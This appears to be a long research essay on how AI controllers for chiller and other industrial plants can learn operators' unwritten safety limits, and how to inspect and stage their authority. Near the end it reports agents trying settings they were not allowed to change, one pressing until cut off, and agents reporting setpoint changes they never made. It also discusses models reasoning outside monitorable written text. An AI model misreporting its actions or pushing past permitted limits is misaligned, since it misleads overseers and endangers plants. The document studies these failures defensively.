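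The better the expert, the fewer such recoveries the program can record. Adding random disturbances during recording helps somewhat, because the expert has to correct them. Bain and Sammut also describe a method in which the expert rates how strongly each control affects each reading, on a scale from 0 to 1, which is easier than stating a rule. The computer uses these ratings to work out plans, including plans for when a control has failed, and then condenses the plans into a decision tree. The method successfully controlled a simulated steel-rolling mill.

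Other researchers kept the recordings but changed what the program learned from them. *Modelling of control skill by qualitative constraints* (1999) attributes part of the problem to clones usually lacking the intermediate goals that people work towards. Suc and Bratko, in *Problem Decomposition for Behavioural Cloning*, had the program learn separately what path the operator tries to follow and how the system responds to its controls. A controller with both models can work out how to return to the path from a state the operator never reached. They report that this usually worked better than copying actions directly. Camacho and Brazdil (2001), in *Improving the Robustness and Encoding Complexity of Behavioural Clones*, also obtained clones that were simpler and more robust than earlier ones.

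Bratko and Šuc, in *Using Machine Learning to Understand Operator's Skill*, go further and use the recordings to extract sub-goals that the operators are not conscious of. This is the strongest reason to prefer recordings to interviews. Sub-goals leave plenty of evidence because operators pursue them repeatedly, but finding a limit requires a different kind of reasoning because it is something operators consistently avoid doing.

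### Inferring what operators avoid

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the example of a traveller who can cross a river by either of two bridges. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but an expert always takes the other bridge because there is a lion on the lower one. An observer who knows that the expert wants a short journey can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge without learning about the lion.

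Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this reasoning into a calculation. They assume that the researchers know the expert's objective and that the expert pursues it well but imperfectly. In a system without chance events, the probability that the expert follows a particular path is then

P(path) = eᴿ / Z

where R is the path's score on the objective and Z is the sum of eᴿ over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Now suppose that a constraint forbids some of the paths, and that these paths together had a share m of the probability. Removing them shrinks Z to (1 − m)Z, so every path that remains becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − m). If the expert followed permitted paths in all of N independent demonstrations, the constraint makes the whole record more likely by a factor of

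(1 / (1 − m))ᴺ

The most plausible constraint is the one that raises this factor the most without forbidding anything the expert did. How much evidence there is for a constraint depends heavily on m:

| Share of the probability that the constraint forbids (m) | Factor after 10 demonstrations | Demonstrations needed for a factor of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 690 |
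| 0.001 | 1.01 | about 6,900 |

If operators cared only about saving electricity, they might shut down the second chiller on half of all evenings. If they never do so in ten evenings, that is strong evidence that they are observing a limit. But if the limit applies only when the other chiller has been tripping, which happens on one evening in fifty, operators without the limit would break it on only one evening in a hundred. Ten evenings without a breach would then be likely even if there were no limit, and gathering as much evidence as for the first limit would take nearly two years of evenings. Records of what operators do therefore contain almost no evidence of limits that matter only in rare situations, and in a critical system those may be the limits that prevent accidents.

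Scobee and Sastry's program would miss this limit even after two years. To avoid inventing constraints, it stops adding them when the best remaining candidate improves the fit by less than a threshold, which they set at 0.1. The improvement is the natural logarithm of 1/(1 − m) regardless of the number of demonstrations, so the program rejects any constraint with m below about 0.095. The engineers could lower the threshold, but in the tests a lower threshold led the program to accept more constraints that did not exist.

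In two of their tests, the program missed some constraints. In the first, a simulated traveller crossed a grid of 81 squares, and the program learned from 100 journeys. It did not identify a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a traveller heading for the bottom-right corner would rarely make that move anyway. In the second, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The program worked out that something was in the middle of the room, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three clear squares as blocked.

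In a real plant, trips happen by chance. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to such systems and also estimates how much risk the expert tolerates. If the calculation treats a trip as chance rather than the operator's choice, each evening with an unreliable chiller doubles the likelihood of the limit, and all the other evenings can be ignored. This makes better use of the data, but ten randomly chosen evenings would most likely include none with an unreliable chiller. The log also has to record trips, and somebody has to include them among the things a constraint might depend on.

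### Forbidding too much

Unless researchers restrict the calculation, it will produce a constraint that forbids everything the expert did not do, because that raises the likelihood the most. Kim, Swamy and colleagues point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that such a constraint transfers badly to new tasks. Their example is a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. From recordings of sandwich-making alone, it might learn never to go near the sink. From recordings of several tasks, it can learn that people do go near the sink but still do not break plates.

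Kim and colleagues prove that enough varied tasks would identify the true constraint exactly, but their sufficient condition requires as many distinct expert strategies as there are combinations of situation and action. A toy plant with 20 situations and 3 actions would need 60 to meet it. The constraint must also make the expert give something up in each one. If two possible constraints differ only in situations that no expert ever enters, the recordings cannot be used to tell them apart.

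They argue that exact identification is the wrong goal. With enough computation, their method can find a constraint under which the controller does the recorded task at least as well as the expert and almost as safely. This guarantee is useful if the controller will keep doing the same job in the same conditions. For new tasks, they guarantee only good average performance, and only if the new tasks resemble the old ones. A controller could have an excellent average and still cause a disaster on one evening in a thousand.

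Operators' lapses cause a different problem, because Scobee and Sastry's method rules out any constraint that even one demonstration breaks. The chiller plants' fixed program broke some of the managers' stated limits, so an engineer who ran the method on its logs would have missed those limits. The method also makes the strong assumption that the operators' objective is known. If operators keep two chillers running because the tenants complain about noise when the second one starts, the method will return a constraint where there is only a preference.

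More recent work mostly loosens restrictions on the form a constraint can take. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) trains a neural network to separate the states that an expert visits from those that a reward-seeking learner visits. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) estimates how safe each state is, including states that no demonstration covers, without trying to recover the constraints. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) teaches simulated robots, including a quadcopter, to avoid collisions. Neural networks can represent limits of almost any shape, but they do not add information about situations that the expert was never tempted to enter. In those situations, the estimate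 depends on how the network happens to generalise.

### Learning from corrections

Engineers can learn more from an expert by letting the machine try the job and recording the expert's corrections. Shiraz and Sammut's *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples Using Ripple-down Rules and Machine learning* describes doing this with a flight simulator. When the autopilot did something wrong, the pilot paused the flight, looked at which rules were active and entered the right action, using an on-screen slider for the elevators and ailerons. The program then compared the current situation with the one that had led to the faulty rule and used the differences as conditions for an exception to that rule.

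At the chiller plant, the result might look like this:

- If one chiller can carry the load, shut down the other,
  - except if the one left running has tripped twice this week, in which case keep both on,
    - except if a technician has since repaired it.

With corrections, nobody has to foresee every exception, because each one is added when a case requires it. The old rule still applies to all other cases, so a correction does not affect those that were already going well. Shiraz and Sammut report that the rules were fairly compact and robust and did not need an excessive number of examples.

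The method fits psychologists' findings that experts' self-reports are limited, since people are better at judging a case than at describing their skill in general. Some parts of flying still happened too fast for the pilots to explain their corrections, so they switched to manual control and demonstrated them, and a learning program added rules from the recording.

Learning from corrections, unlike learning from recordings, requires somebody to watch the controller. On a real plant, that person also has to object before the harm occurs, so it is safer for the controller to propose actions than to take them. The program can offer only recorded differences as conditions for an exception. If the log has no column for trips, the evening with the unreliable chiller looks just like the ordinary evening before it, and the operator can reject the shutdown but cannot define the exception. The operator's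 complaint is still valuable because engineers can learn from it that a measurement is missing, which they would not have learned from a log of past behaviour.

### Language models that read the plant's documents

Interviews, recordings and corrections take skilled people's time. Language models can collect what a plant has already written down much faster. *FacProcessTwin* (Pulse, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gave a language model an Australian food manufacturer's food-safety procedures, which described how to make 16 products. The system had to build a live diagram of each process and attach the plant's sensor readings to the right steps.

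The system found 214 of the 225 steps in the 16 processes and added 10 that were wrong. It took about 5 minutes per product, compared with 32 minutes by hand, although the manual figure comes from only one person. Three other language models gave almost the same results, which suggests that the documents were the main limit on accuracy.

The documents did not specify, for instance, which of two cookers each product used. The system attached readings from both, making 32 incorrect connections. Its designers had told it to ask the operator when two readings were candidates for the same step, but they had not anticipated that two machines could be candidates too, so it did not ask.

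Asking worked well when the ambiguity had been anticipated. In 20 cases, a step had two plausible interpretations. One of these steps holds food at a high temperature to sterilise it, so using the wrong sensor could be dangerous. A version of the system that couldn't ask got 15 of the 20 wrong, which is worse than random guessing. The version that could ask got none wrong, because it left all 20 decisions to the operator. Operators had to answer an average of two questions per product. Ambiguities like these could also give interviewers the specific cases they need.

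A language model can also use documents to give a learning controller a head start. A controller trained by reinforcement learning normally has to discover by trial and error what each of its settings does. *LLM-Guided Contextual Action Evaluation for Operational Decisions in Industrial Processes* (Zong, Jia and He, 2026) proposes having a language model read the plant's manuals before training and write a set of cards. Each card records which reading a setting affects, in which direction and after what delay. A card for the chiller plant might state that running the cooling-tower fans faster lowers the temperature of the water returning to the chillers within a few minutes.

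A manual cannot show how strong the effect is after a year of scale and dirt, so the controller gives each card a weight between 0 and 2, starting at 1, and adjusts it to fit the plant's recent responses. The language model takes no part in running the plant. Zong and colleagues present this as a hypothesis and report no results. They suggest testing it by shuffling the cards so that they describe the wrong settings. If the controller still learns just as quickly, the knowledge in the manuals was not helping.

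Even if the method works, the cards describe only how the plant behaves, not which outcomes people want to avoid. Zong and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the method makes control safer. A controller that learns faster with the same incomplete objective could take a harmful action sooner.

### Limits that no method recovers

The methods fail in different places, which becomes clearer when they are applied to particular limits:

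| Limit | Written rules | Imitation | Inferred constraints | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start pump A before pump B, for a reason everybody has forgotten | Only if somebody mentions the habit | Yes | Yes, after about ten starts | If somebody notices the change |
| Keep two chillers on when one has been tripping | If somebody asks the right question | Only if the log includes trips | Only from long logs that include trips | If an operator is watching that evening |
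| Shut down a chiller that sounds wrong | The words, but not the sound | Only with a microphone | Only with a microphone | The objection, but not the sound |

Recordings can reveal the pump order. If both orders are otherwise equally good, operators under no constraint should start pump B first about half the time, so ten starts in a row with B first are 1,024 times more likely if there is a constraint than if there is none. The engineers would know that there is a pattern to respect, even though no operator could have explained it. They still would not know whether it protects a seal or is only a habit, so they could not safely decide when to make an exception.

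Extra sensors can help with the third limit, but somebody first has to realise that the operators are listening to something, as Rasmussen's operators listened to the clicking of relays. An engineer who compared the operators' actions with the logged instrument readings might notice that they sometimes reacted to something that was not in the log, and could then find out what it was.

None of the methods can recover a limit for a situation that has never arisen during recording, appears in no document and occurs to nobody when asked. A refrigerant leak during solvent cleaning may be such a situation at many plants. Operators might know at once what to do if it happened, which would count as knowledge, but until then they have done nothing that a machine could learn from. Engineers can stage rare events in a simulator and watch how operators respond, and a language model could suggest many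 more events than a meeting would. This would still miss any event that no person or model suggests.

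## Can inspecting a controller reveal a missing constraint?

Even if engineers carefully interview operators and study their records, a controller that is ready to run will probably still lack some constraints. The engineers can then look for what is missing by showing experts what the controller does and why. AI researchers call a system interpretable if people can explain it in terms humans understand, although the word has no agreed meaning, according to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016).

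### The argument from incompleteness

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need explanations when they cannot completely formalise a problem. Software that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because its mistakes do little harm or long use has shown that it works. A medical system that optimises a patient's cholesterol does need one if its objective leaves out whether the patient will keep to the treatment.

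Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. If engineers are unsure where a missile is, they can assign a probability to each possible position and use those probabilities in their calculations, but they cannot do this for a constraint they have left out.

Applied to a plant, the argument has four steps:

1. The specification omits limits that matter, and nobody can list them all.
2. Experts can still recognise a breach when they see one.
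3. An explanation shows them what the controller does and why.
4. They can therefore check the controller against limits that they could not have written down.

The first two steps are well supported. Facility managers could judge situations but could not list their constraints, and people in the grammar experiments were much better at marking the faulty part of a string than at stating the rules.

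The third step is weaker because an explanation gives the reasons for a choice, and a missing constraint is not one of them. For example, a controller might propose shutting down one of two chillers and explain, truthfully and completely, that "one chiller can carry tonight's load and will use less energy." The operator objects because the remaining chiller has tripped twice this week, and would have objected just as quickly without the explanation.

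The explanation does help with other evenings, because the operator can infer from it that the controller will do the same whenever the load is low, regardless of the history of the machine left running. The engineers can then add a trip count to the controller's inputs before an evening when that history matters.

A general rule is harder for an expert to check than a single proposal, however, because the proposal provides a case to react to, while the rule leaves the expert to think of the exceptions. This is close to the listing task that the managers found so hard. The condition that kept the spoilers locked at Warsaw fits in one sentence, but a reader would have had to imagine a fast landing on one gear on a wet runway to see the problem. The fourth step therefore holds only for cases that somebody sees or thinks of.

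### Testing the chiller controller

Luo and colleagues inspected their controller in a different way. They changed one of its actions and looked at how its predictions changed.

The team had less than a year of historical data, all from the fixed program, which always responds to the same conditions in the same way. Many settings hardly varied. Suppose the program runs two chillers whenever the load exceeds 500 tons. A model can then predict energy use from the load alone, and ignoring the number of chillers doesn't make its predictions on this data less accurate. The team found that their model often predicted well from the sensor readings while ignoring the actions completely.

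Such a model could forecast an electricity bill, but it is useless for control. The controller has to choose among up to 100,000 combinations of settings, and the model would predict the same energy use for all of them. If its temperature predictions had the same fault, it would predict that either every action satisfies the temperature cap or none does. A correctly written constraint in the specification could then have no effect on which action the controller chose.

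To detect the fault, the team collected a few dozen relationships that experts knew and checked them against the historical data. For example, the experts knew that running too many chillers at low load wastes energy, and the data showed how much. The team turned each relationship into tests. One test took a recorded moment with two chillers running, changed only that number to one, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected change. Another raised or lowered a chiller setpoint of 42°F by half a degree.

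Early versions of the model did not react to such changes. The team then cut the 176 available measurements to 50 and gave each group of predictions only the inputs relevant to it. Test scores improved, and the team accepted that the ordinary prediction error sometimes rose. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, even though these pumps use a lot of power. One remedy was to train only on the learning controller's more varied data and discard the fixed program's data, which was about ten times as plentiful.

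Eventually there were too many tests for anyone to read one by one, so the team combined them into a single score:

score = average over relationships of (average error in the predicted change ÷ typical size of the change)

A lower score is better. The team chose the divisor for energy use by hand because most of the variation came from the weather. This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model.

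An average can hide a serious mistake. Suppose model A has an error of 0.10 on each of 30 relationships, so its error averages 0.10. Model B has an error of 0.05 on 29 of them and 1.00 on the last, so its error averages about 0.08 and it ranks higher. But B's error on the last relationship is as large as the effect being modeled. If that relationship is how shutting down a chiller affects the water temperature, A is the safer choice. Engineers could prevent this by also setting a maximum error for each relationship that matters for safety.

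Tests like these can catch a model that reverses, underestimates or misses a known effect. They can't catch a mistake about an effect that nobody thought to test, and because each test changes only one action, they can miss effects that appear only when actions are combined. They also check only how the plant behaves, not what people want from it. Even if a model perfectly predicted how fast the water would warm up after a trip, the controller could still leave the clinic dependent on one unreliable chiller.

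Luo and colleagues could not measure how much the tests improved the controller, because comparing versions fairly would have taken too long. But the tests exposed a serious fault that the usual accuracy figures had not shown. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warns that researchers can mislead themselves by relying on unverified intuitions. The team had some protection against this because they decided beforehand what a good model should predict.

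### Controllers that people can read

Engineers can also build a controller that people can read directly. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes one that keeps a satellite pointing the right way. For each axis, the controller looks up the thrust in a small table. The table for yaw (rotation left or right) has three rows for the angle and five columns for how fast the angle is changing. If the satellite has turned too far and is still turning quickly in the same direction, the controller applies full thrust. If the angle and its rate of change are both acceptable, it applies none. In a detailed simulation, this strategy was smooth and fuel-efficient.

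An engineer can check all 15 cells in a few minutes and would probably notice a wrong entry. But Sammut points out that the table covers the expected situations only if all the thrusters are working. No cell is wrong, so the engineer would find this gap only by asking what else could vary.

The chiller controller was partly readable too. Switching a chiller off has effects that last for hours, but the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so Luo and colleagues wrote rules to decide how many chillers to run. An operator could have read those rules and asked why they did not mention trips, but could not have read the neural networks that guided the other settings in the same way.

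The evidence is mixed on the usual objection to readable controllers, that they perform worse. In the chiller trials, the learning controller used less energy than the fixed program of readable rules. But in the simulations by Zhao and colleagues, one simple rule came close to the best possible settings and another beat a learning controller. Sammut's survey leaves out neural networks because they are hard to interpret, so it does not compare them with readable controllers.

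Large sets of rules can also be hard to read. Each autopilot in "Learning to Fly" had 28 decision trees. Pruning made them more readable but could delete a rare precaution. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists interpretable reinforcement learning among the field's ten main technical challenges.

Alternatively, engineers can keep the neural network and fit a readable approximation to it after training. *Explaining Explanations* (2018) notes that the most accurate explanations are hard to read, and the most readable ones often predict poorly. A decision tree that agrees with the network 99% of the time would still be wrong about more than 1,000 of the chiller controller's decisions in a year. These errors are likely to include unusual conditions, where missing constraints often matter, because the tree has few examples of them to learn from. Running the plant with the tree itself avoids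 this discrepancy.

### Machines have tacit knowledge too

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell also applies to neural networks. Developers can print out every number in a network and still be unable to say what it has learned. The operator therefore lacks whatever the network has learned about fine adjustments to the cooling towers, just as the controller lacks the operator's knowledge of the unreliable chiller.

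If a network learns only from raw data, it may share few concepts with the experts who have to check it. Surgical markings on the skin next to harmless moles easily misled one commercially approved system for detecting melanoma. A dermatologist would know to ignore the markings, but might not suspect that they affected the system's answer.

Some of what networks learn matches human concepts. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* nevertheless found many human chess concepts in the program's internal activity.

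Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people did not already have. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers recorded its internal activity along the line of play it preferred, z⁺, and along a worse line, z⁻. They then searched for a simple vector v, with few entries other than zero, such that

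v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ  at every position t

Such a vector represents something that the preferred line has more of. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero find the right moves in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those concepts did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human games. Of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would remain after both steps.

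Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then attempted new puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

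The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero uses a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which weakens the opponent's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied that concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

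Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept, which seems right. The study had only four players and no comparison group, and the first puzzles may simply have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. The scores could also understate what they learned. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that in the final round the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose a different one.

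The grandmasters learned from unlabeled examples, and the researchers could describe the concepts only approximately, so the knowledge passed from a machine to people while remaining largely tacit. Such knowledge may be enough to improve someone's chess, but it does not give a safety engineer a statement to check.

Chess also has a complete objective. AlphaZero is usually right when it and a grandmaster choose different moves, so it makes sense to judge the grandmaster's move by AlphaZero's. But an operator who would choose a different action from a controller may know about a limit that the controller's objective omits.

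### Turning advice into questions

A method for giving people advice might help find such limits. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, had people manage a virtual kitchen by assigning tasks to three workers with different abilities. They trained a neural network to play the game well, then searched for the single if-then tip that would most improve people's results if they followed it. They used this approach instead of picking the most common difference between the people and the network because many differences hardly affect the result.

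Players who saw the tip did substantially better than those who saw no tip or one chosen by a simpler method. With experience, they also found improvements that went beyond the tip.

At a chiller plant, the same search might produce the tip "if the load is below 400 tons, shut down the second chiller". Giving operators this tip could teach them to abandon a sensible precaution, so engineers could instead ask them why they don't already do it. The search finds actions that score well on the stated objective but that operators avoid, and an unstated constraint is a likely reason for avoiding them. The operators would need to feel free to say that the tip is wrong.

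How much people gain from advice also depends on what they already understand. *Learning and understanding human skill* (Urbančič, 2001) describes six volunteers who learned to control a simulated crane from its instrument readings, without knowing it was a crane. After 200 attempts each, they compared strategies and then made 50 more. Two improved significantly. One cut their best time from about 76 seconds to 57 and credited the improvement to a single number they had not known before. Another, who had not developed a consistent strategy, found the advice confusing. In a second experiment with a physical model crane, one volunteer could not improve after the discussion because he was too used to his own method. This advice came from other volunteers, but explanations from a machine may have the same problem.

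### Reading large models

An AI agent built on a language model can write out its reasoning for operators and monitoring software to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why researchers at the AI company Anthropic worry about relying on this written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent might therefore shut down a chiller without first writing anything an operator could object to.

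Researchers are also trying to read models' internal activity. Lindsey thinks it is more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring of this activity because models may put less of their thinking into words. Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus on explaining a model's mechanisms completely, but now prioritizes work that could improve safety within 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

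*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes one obstacle to getting a complete account of a model by reading its weights like a program. Weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one part of a model affects another. Because models fit many features into limited space, they can have large weights between parts that are never active together. These weights look important but do nothing useful.

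Other recent work is more encouraging. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that people can describe individual neurons concisely and predict when they will be active. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes an improved version of a tool that lists the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. The new version finds the intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably.

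Suppose an agent reads the maintenance log and then shuts down a chiller. With a tool like this, an engineer might be able to check whether the agent represented the other machine as unreliable when it made the decision. If it didn't, the agent may need a better way to handle the log. If it did and went ahead anyway, the engineer may need to change its training or add an interlock. But an engineer who hasn't heard about the trips has no reason to check for that concept.

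### The right case and the right person

The main difficulty with any kind of inspection is showing a revealing case to someone who can recognise it. Suppose a missing constraint matters in ten of the 105,120 decisions a controller makes in a year, and operators review 20 randomly chosen decisions every day. They have about a 51% chance of seeing at least one of the ten during the year. If only one of three operators would recognise the problem, and each reviewed decision goes to one of them at random, the chance that this operator sees at least one of the ten is about 21%.

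Engineers can improve these odds by choosing cases deliberately. They could start with decisions where the controller departs from what operators usually do, especially where a mistake would be serious, and add simulations of faults that have not yet happened. The operator also needs to see the relevant facts, such as recent trips, alongside each decision.

Explanations can also take up operators' attention. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that people running a plant may have to understand an explanation quickly, and recommend testing explanations on real experts doing the real task. Engineers could remove a known limit from a controller's specification and see how many operators notice. Some operators would see only the proposed actions, some would also see the machine's explanations, and others would get explanations from a colleague. If the machine's explanations did not help operators find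 the missing limit, their time would be better spent reviewing more cases.

Who reviews a controller's proposal could matter more than how the explanation is worded. An operator who reset the tripped chiller on Tuesday would object as soon as the controller proposed to rely on it. An equally skilled engineer in another city, who didn't know about the trip, could read a full and accurate explanation of the same proposal and approve it.

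## How much authority can an AI controller safely be given?

An operator who knows about the tripping chiller can stop a bad action only if the controller has to propose it first. That depends on how much authority the controller has, which the plant's owner can increase in steps. At first the controller might only monitor the plant and record what it would have done. It might then advise the operators, later change some settings itself within fixed limits, and finally run the plant alone.

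NCC Group's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the consultancy wrote for Britain's nuclear regulator, uses much the same levels, except that its lowest is giving operators information. NCC Group recommends working out how to justify the levels up to limited control before attempting full autonomy.

### What each level can reveal

| Level | Who changes the settings | New evidence about missing limits | What can stay hidden |
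|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Operators | Cases where the controller would have acted differently | Effects of the controller's own choices |
| Advising | Operators, after seeing a proposal | Objections and the reasons for them | Bad proposals that operators accept |
| Acting within limits | The controller, inside a permitted range | Wear, complaints and operators' interventions | Slow harm, and dangers outside the range |
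| Acting alone | The controller | Near misses and accidents | Harm that nobody traces to the controller |

While the controller only monitors the system, engineers can compare what it would have done with what the operators did. On the quiet evening, it would have shut down a chiller that the operator kept running, and the next morning somebody could ask the operator why.

However, rare limits may not come up. If the limit about unreliable chillers matters on one evening in a hundred, it has about a 60% chance of mattering at least once in 90 evenings. For a limit that matters on one evening in a thousand, the chance is about 9%. The plant also stays in conditions that the operators chose, so the controller never has to deal with the results of its own decisions.

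Before letting the controller advise, the owner could require a long run of disagreements that reveal no new limit. Suppose experts review 300 disagreements in a row and find no missing limit. If the cases are independent and the experts would have recognised a missing limit, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such disagreements involve one. But with 15 disagreements a day, a rate of 1% would still mean about one such case a week.

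Once the controller is advising, operators decide whether to accept each proposal, and their objections can go into the specification. Acceptance is weaker evidence, because operators may approve a proposal without checking it. NCC Group warns that operators who have seen a system do well on easy cases may trust it too much on hard ones.

The owner can measure this by planting bad proposals and having software block any that an operator approves. Suppose operators reject 16 of 20 planted proposals, and over the same period reject 12 real ones for reasons missing from the specification. If they catch real problems at the same rate, there were about 15 such problems and about three got through. The true number missed is probably higher, because the planted mistakes are ones somebody thought of, and operators are likely to find those easier to spot.

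A controller that acts within limits can still have effects nobody predicted, such as a noisy pump or complaints from tenants. The owner therefore has to choose limits within which even the worst action would do only tolerable harm. This is hard because settings that are safe individually can be dangerous together. The chiller controller had twelve settings, and ten possible values for each would give a trillion combinations. NCC Group also points out that a random number generator kept within the same limits would be just as safe, so the owner still has to show that the AI system is useful.

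Giving an AI controller full autonomy produces little additional evidence about its safety except when something goes wrong. NCC Group expects that, without significant progress in assurance, full autonomy will suit only systems that do not affect safety or those under an external restriction, such as a robot in an enclosed space.

Evidence from one level may also no longer apply when the controller changes. Retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways not obviously connected to the new data, and NCC Group thinks it will usually be infeasible to justify a controller that keeps learning in service. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day. Engineers who wanted to do the same at a plant could freeze each version and test it before use. In their tutorial on fault recovery, Vyas and colleagues suggest that engineers replay a set of recorded faults after every update to a language model.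 The operators' past objections would be a good addition to that set.

### AI agents on a working plant

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) reports an early trial in which language-model agents could change one setting at a time on a real air-handling plant in South Korea. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber used by several research groups. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the air's dew point (the temperature at which moisture condenses) from below −24°C to between −24°C and −21°C, making the air slightly less dry. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6°C, and any rise from 0.3°C to 0.9°C counted as success.

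Every command went through a safety layer of ordinary software, which checked whether the agent was allowed to use that setting, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed something. It also limited the size of each change, the total change and how soon one change could follow another.

The agents reached their target in 12 of the 14 runs. They reached the target dew point within 21 minutes of the first accepted command in all eight dew point runs, and the target temperature within 65 minutes in four of the six temperature runs. The other two started after daytime experiments had left the chamber unusually warm, so they do not show whether the target was reachable.

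The safety layer received 61 commands and refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The agent tried to change the chilled-water setpoint | 11 |
| It tried to change the drying unit's setpoint | 3 |
| It tried to change the fan's setpoint | 1 |
| The total change would have been too large | 9 |
| A single step was too large | 1 |

Joo and Kim had told the agents the goal but not which setting they could change or how far, so the agents had to learn the limits from the refusals. The 25 refusals therefore don't represent 25 dangerous actions. The plant's documentation advises adjusting the chilled water together with the supply air, which probably explains the 11 attempts to do so. In the temperature task, the layer allowed the supply-air setpoint to move by 3°C in total. Each degree warms the chamber by 0.15°C to 0.2°C, so the agent could raise the chamber temperature by about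 0.5°C, which was enough to succeed but less than the 0.6°C it had been told to aim for. One agent kept requesting more until five refusals in a row ended the run.

Telling agents the limits and counting the remaining breaches would better test whether they respect limits. But the refusals support Joo and Kim's conclusion that an agent will try any setting that its knowledge of the plant connects with its goal. If the agents had controlled the plant directly, the refused commands would have taken effect.

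In at least four runs, the agents also reported setpoint changes they had not made. One agent sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes in that time, four of them with readings that supposedly confirmed them. An owner deciding whether to give an agent more authority should therefore rely on the safety layer's log and ignore the agent's own account.

Joo and Kim's other experiments suggest another reason to put an operator's objection straight into the agent's instructions, or into the safety layer if engineers can write it as a rule. In tests on past incidents, agents that could search the plant's operating journal did so in only 4 of 80 trials. When the researchers took the lesson of one incident out of the agents' instructions and left it only in the journal, the average score on that incident fell from 0.89 to 0.64.

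### The model proposes and fixed checks decide

Recent designs for handling faults keep the language model away from the controls. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Action*, tested one such design on two simulated plants, a set of mixing tanks and a chemical reactor. When a fault appears, the model receives the relevant facts about the plant and proposes a way to recover. A simulator predicts the result, and ordinary software checks it against the plant's limits. If the proposal fails this check, the model receives the reason and tries again. After a set number of failures, a conventional safety system takes over.

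In one scenario, deposits build up in the reactor's cooling system. The cooling valve opens nearly all the way, but the reactor keeps getting hotter. The model proposes feeding in less material, which reduces both heat and output. An operator might make the same trade-off, and the engineers did not have to write a rule for it.

GPT-4.1-mini recovered the reactor in 28 of 30 runs, and the older GPT-4o-mini in 23. Most of the older model's failures came with the cooling valve stuck almost shut, a fault it recovered from in only 4 of 10 runs. It kept proposing settings that the simulator predicted would not work, until it ran out of attempts and the fallback took over. The checks therefore let even a fairly weak model attempt a recovery without its bad settings reaching the plant. Newer models would probably need the fallback less often.

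*Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants* (Fu and Gabriel, 2026) describes an assistant already in use at two gas power plants. The equipment maker GE Vernova supplies it to help engineers find out why a turbine shut itself down. The control logic has tens of thousands of connected blocks, and tracing a shutdown back through them by hand can take hours. The assistant can read plant data but cannot change any setting.

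In GE Vernova's first prototype, an AI model read the logic diagrams from a 6,979-page PDF. This took 3.1 hours on four powerful processors, and only about half of the connections it reported were correct. The team then asked the controls engineers about the source of the diagrams and learned that the design software could export all the connections as a table. Ordinary software loaded the table in under ten seconds. The engineers had known about the export, but it was not part of their usual routine and the team had not known to ask.

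In the second prototype, an AI agent planned its own search through the connections for each question. But users needed only eight kinds of search, so the team wrote a fixed procedure for each:

| | Agent plans the search | Fixed procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correct | 85% | 94% |
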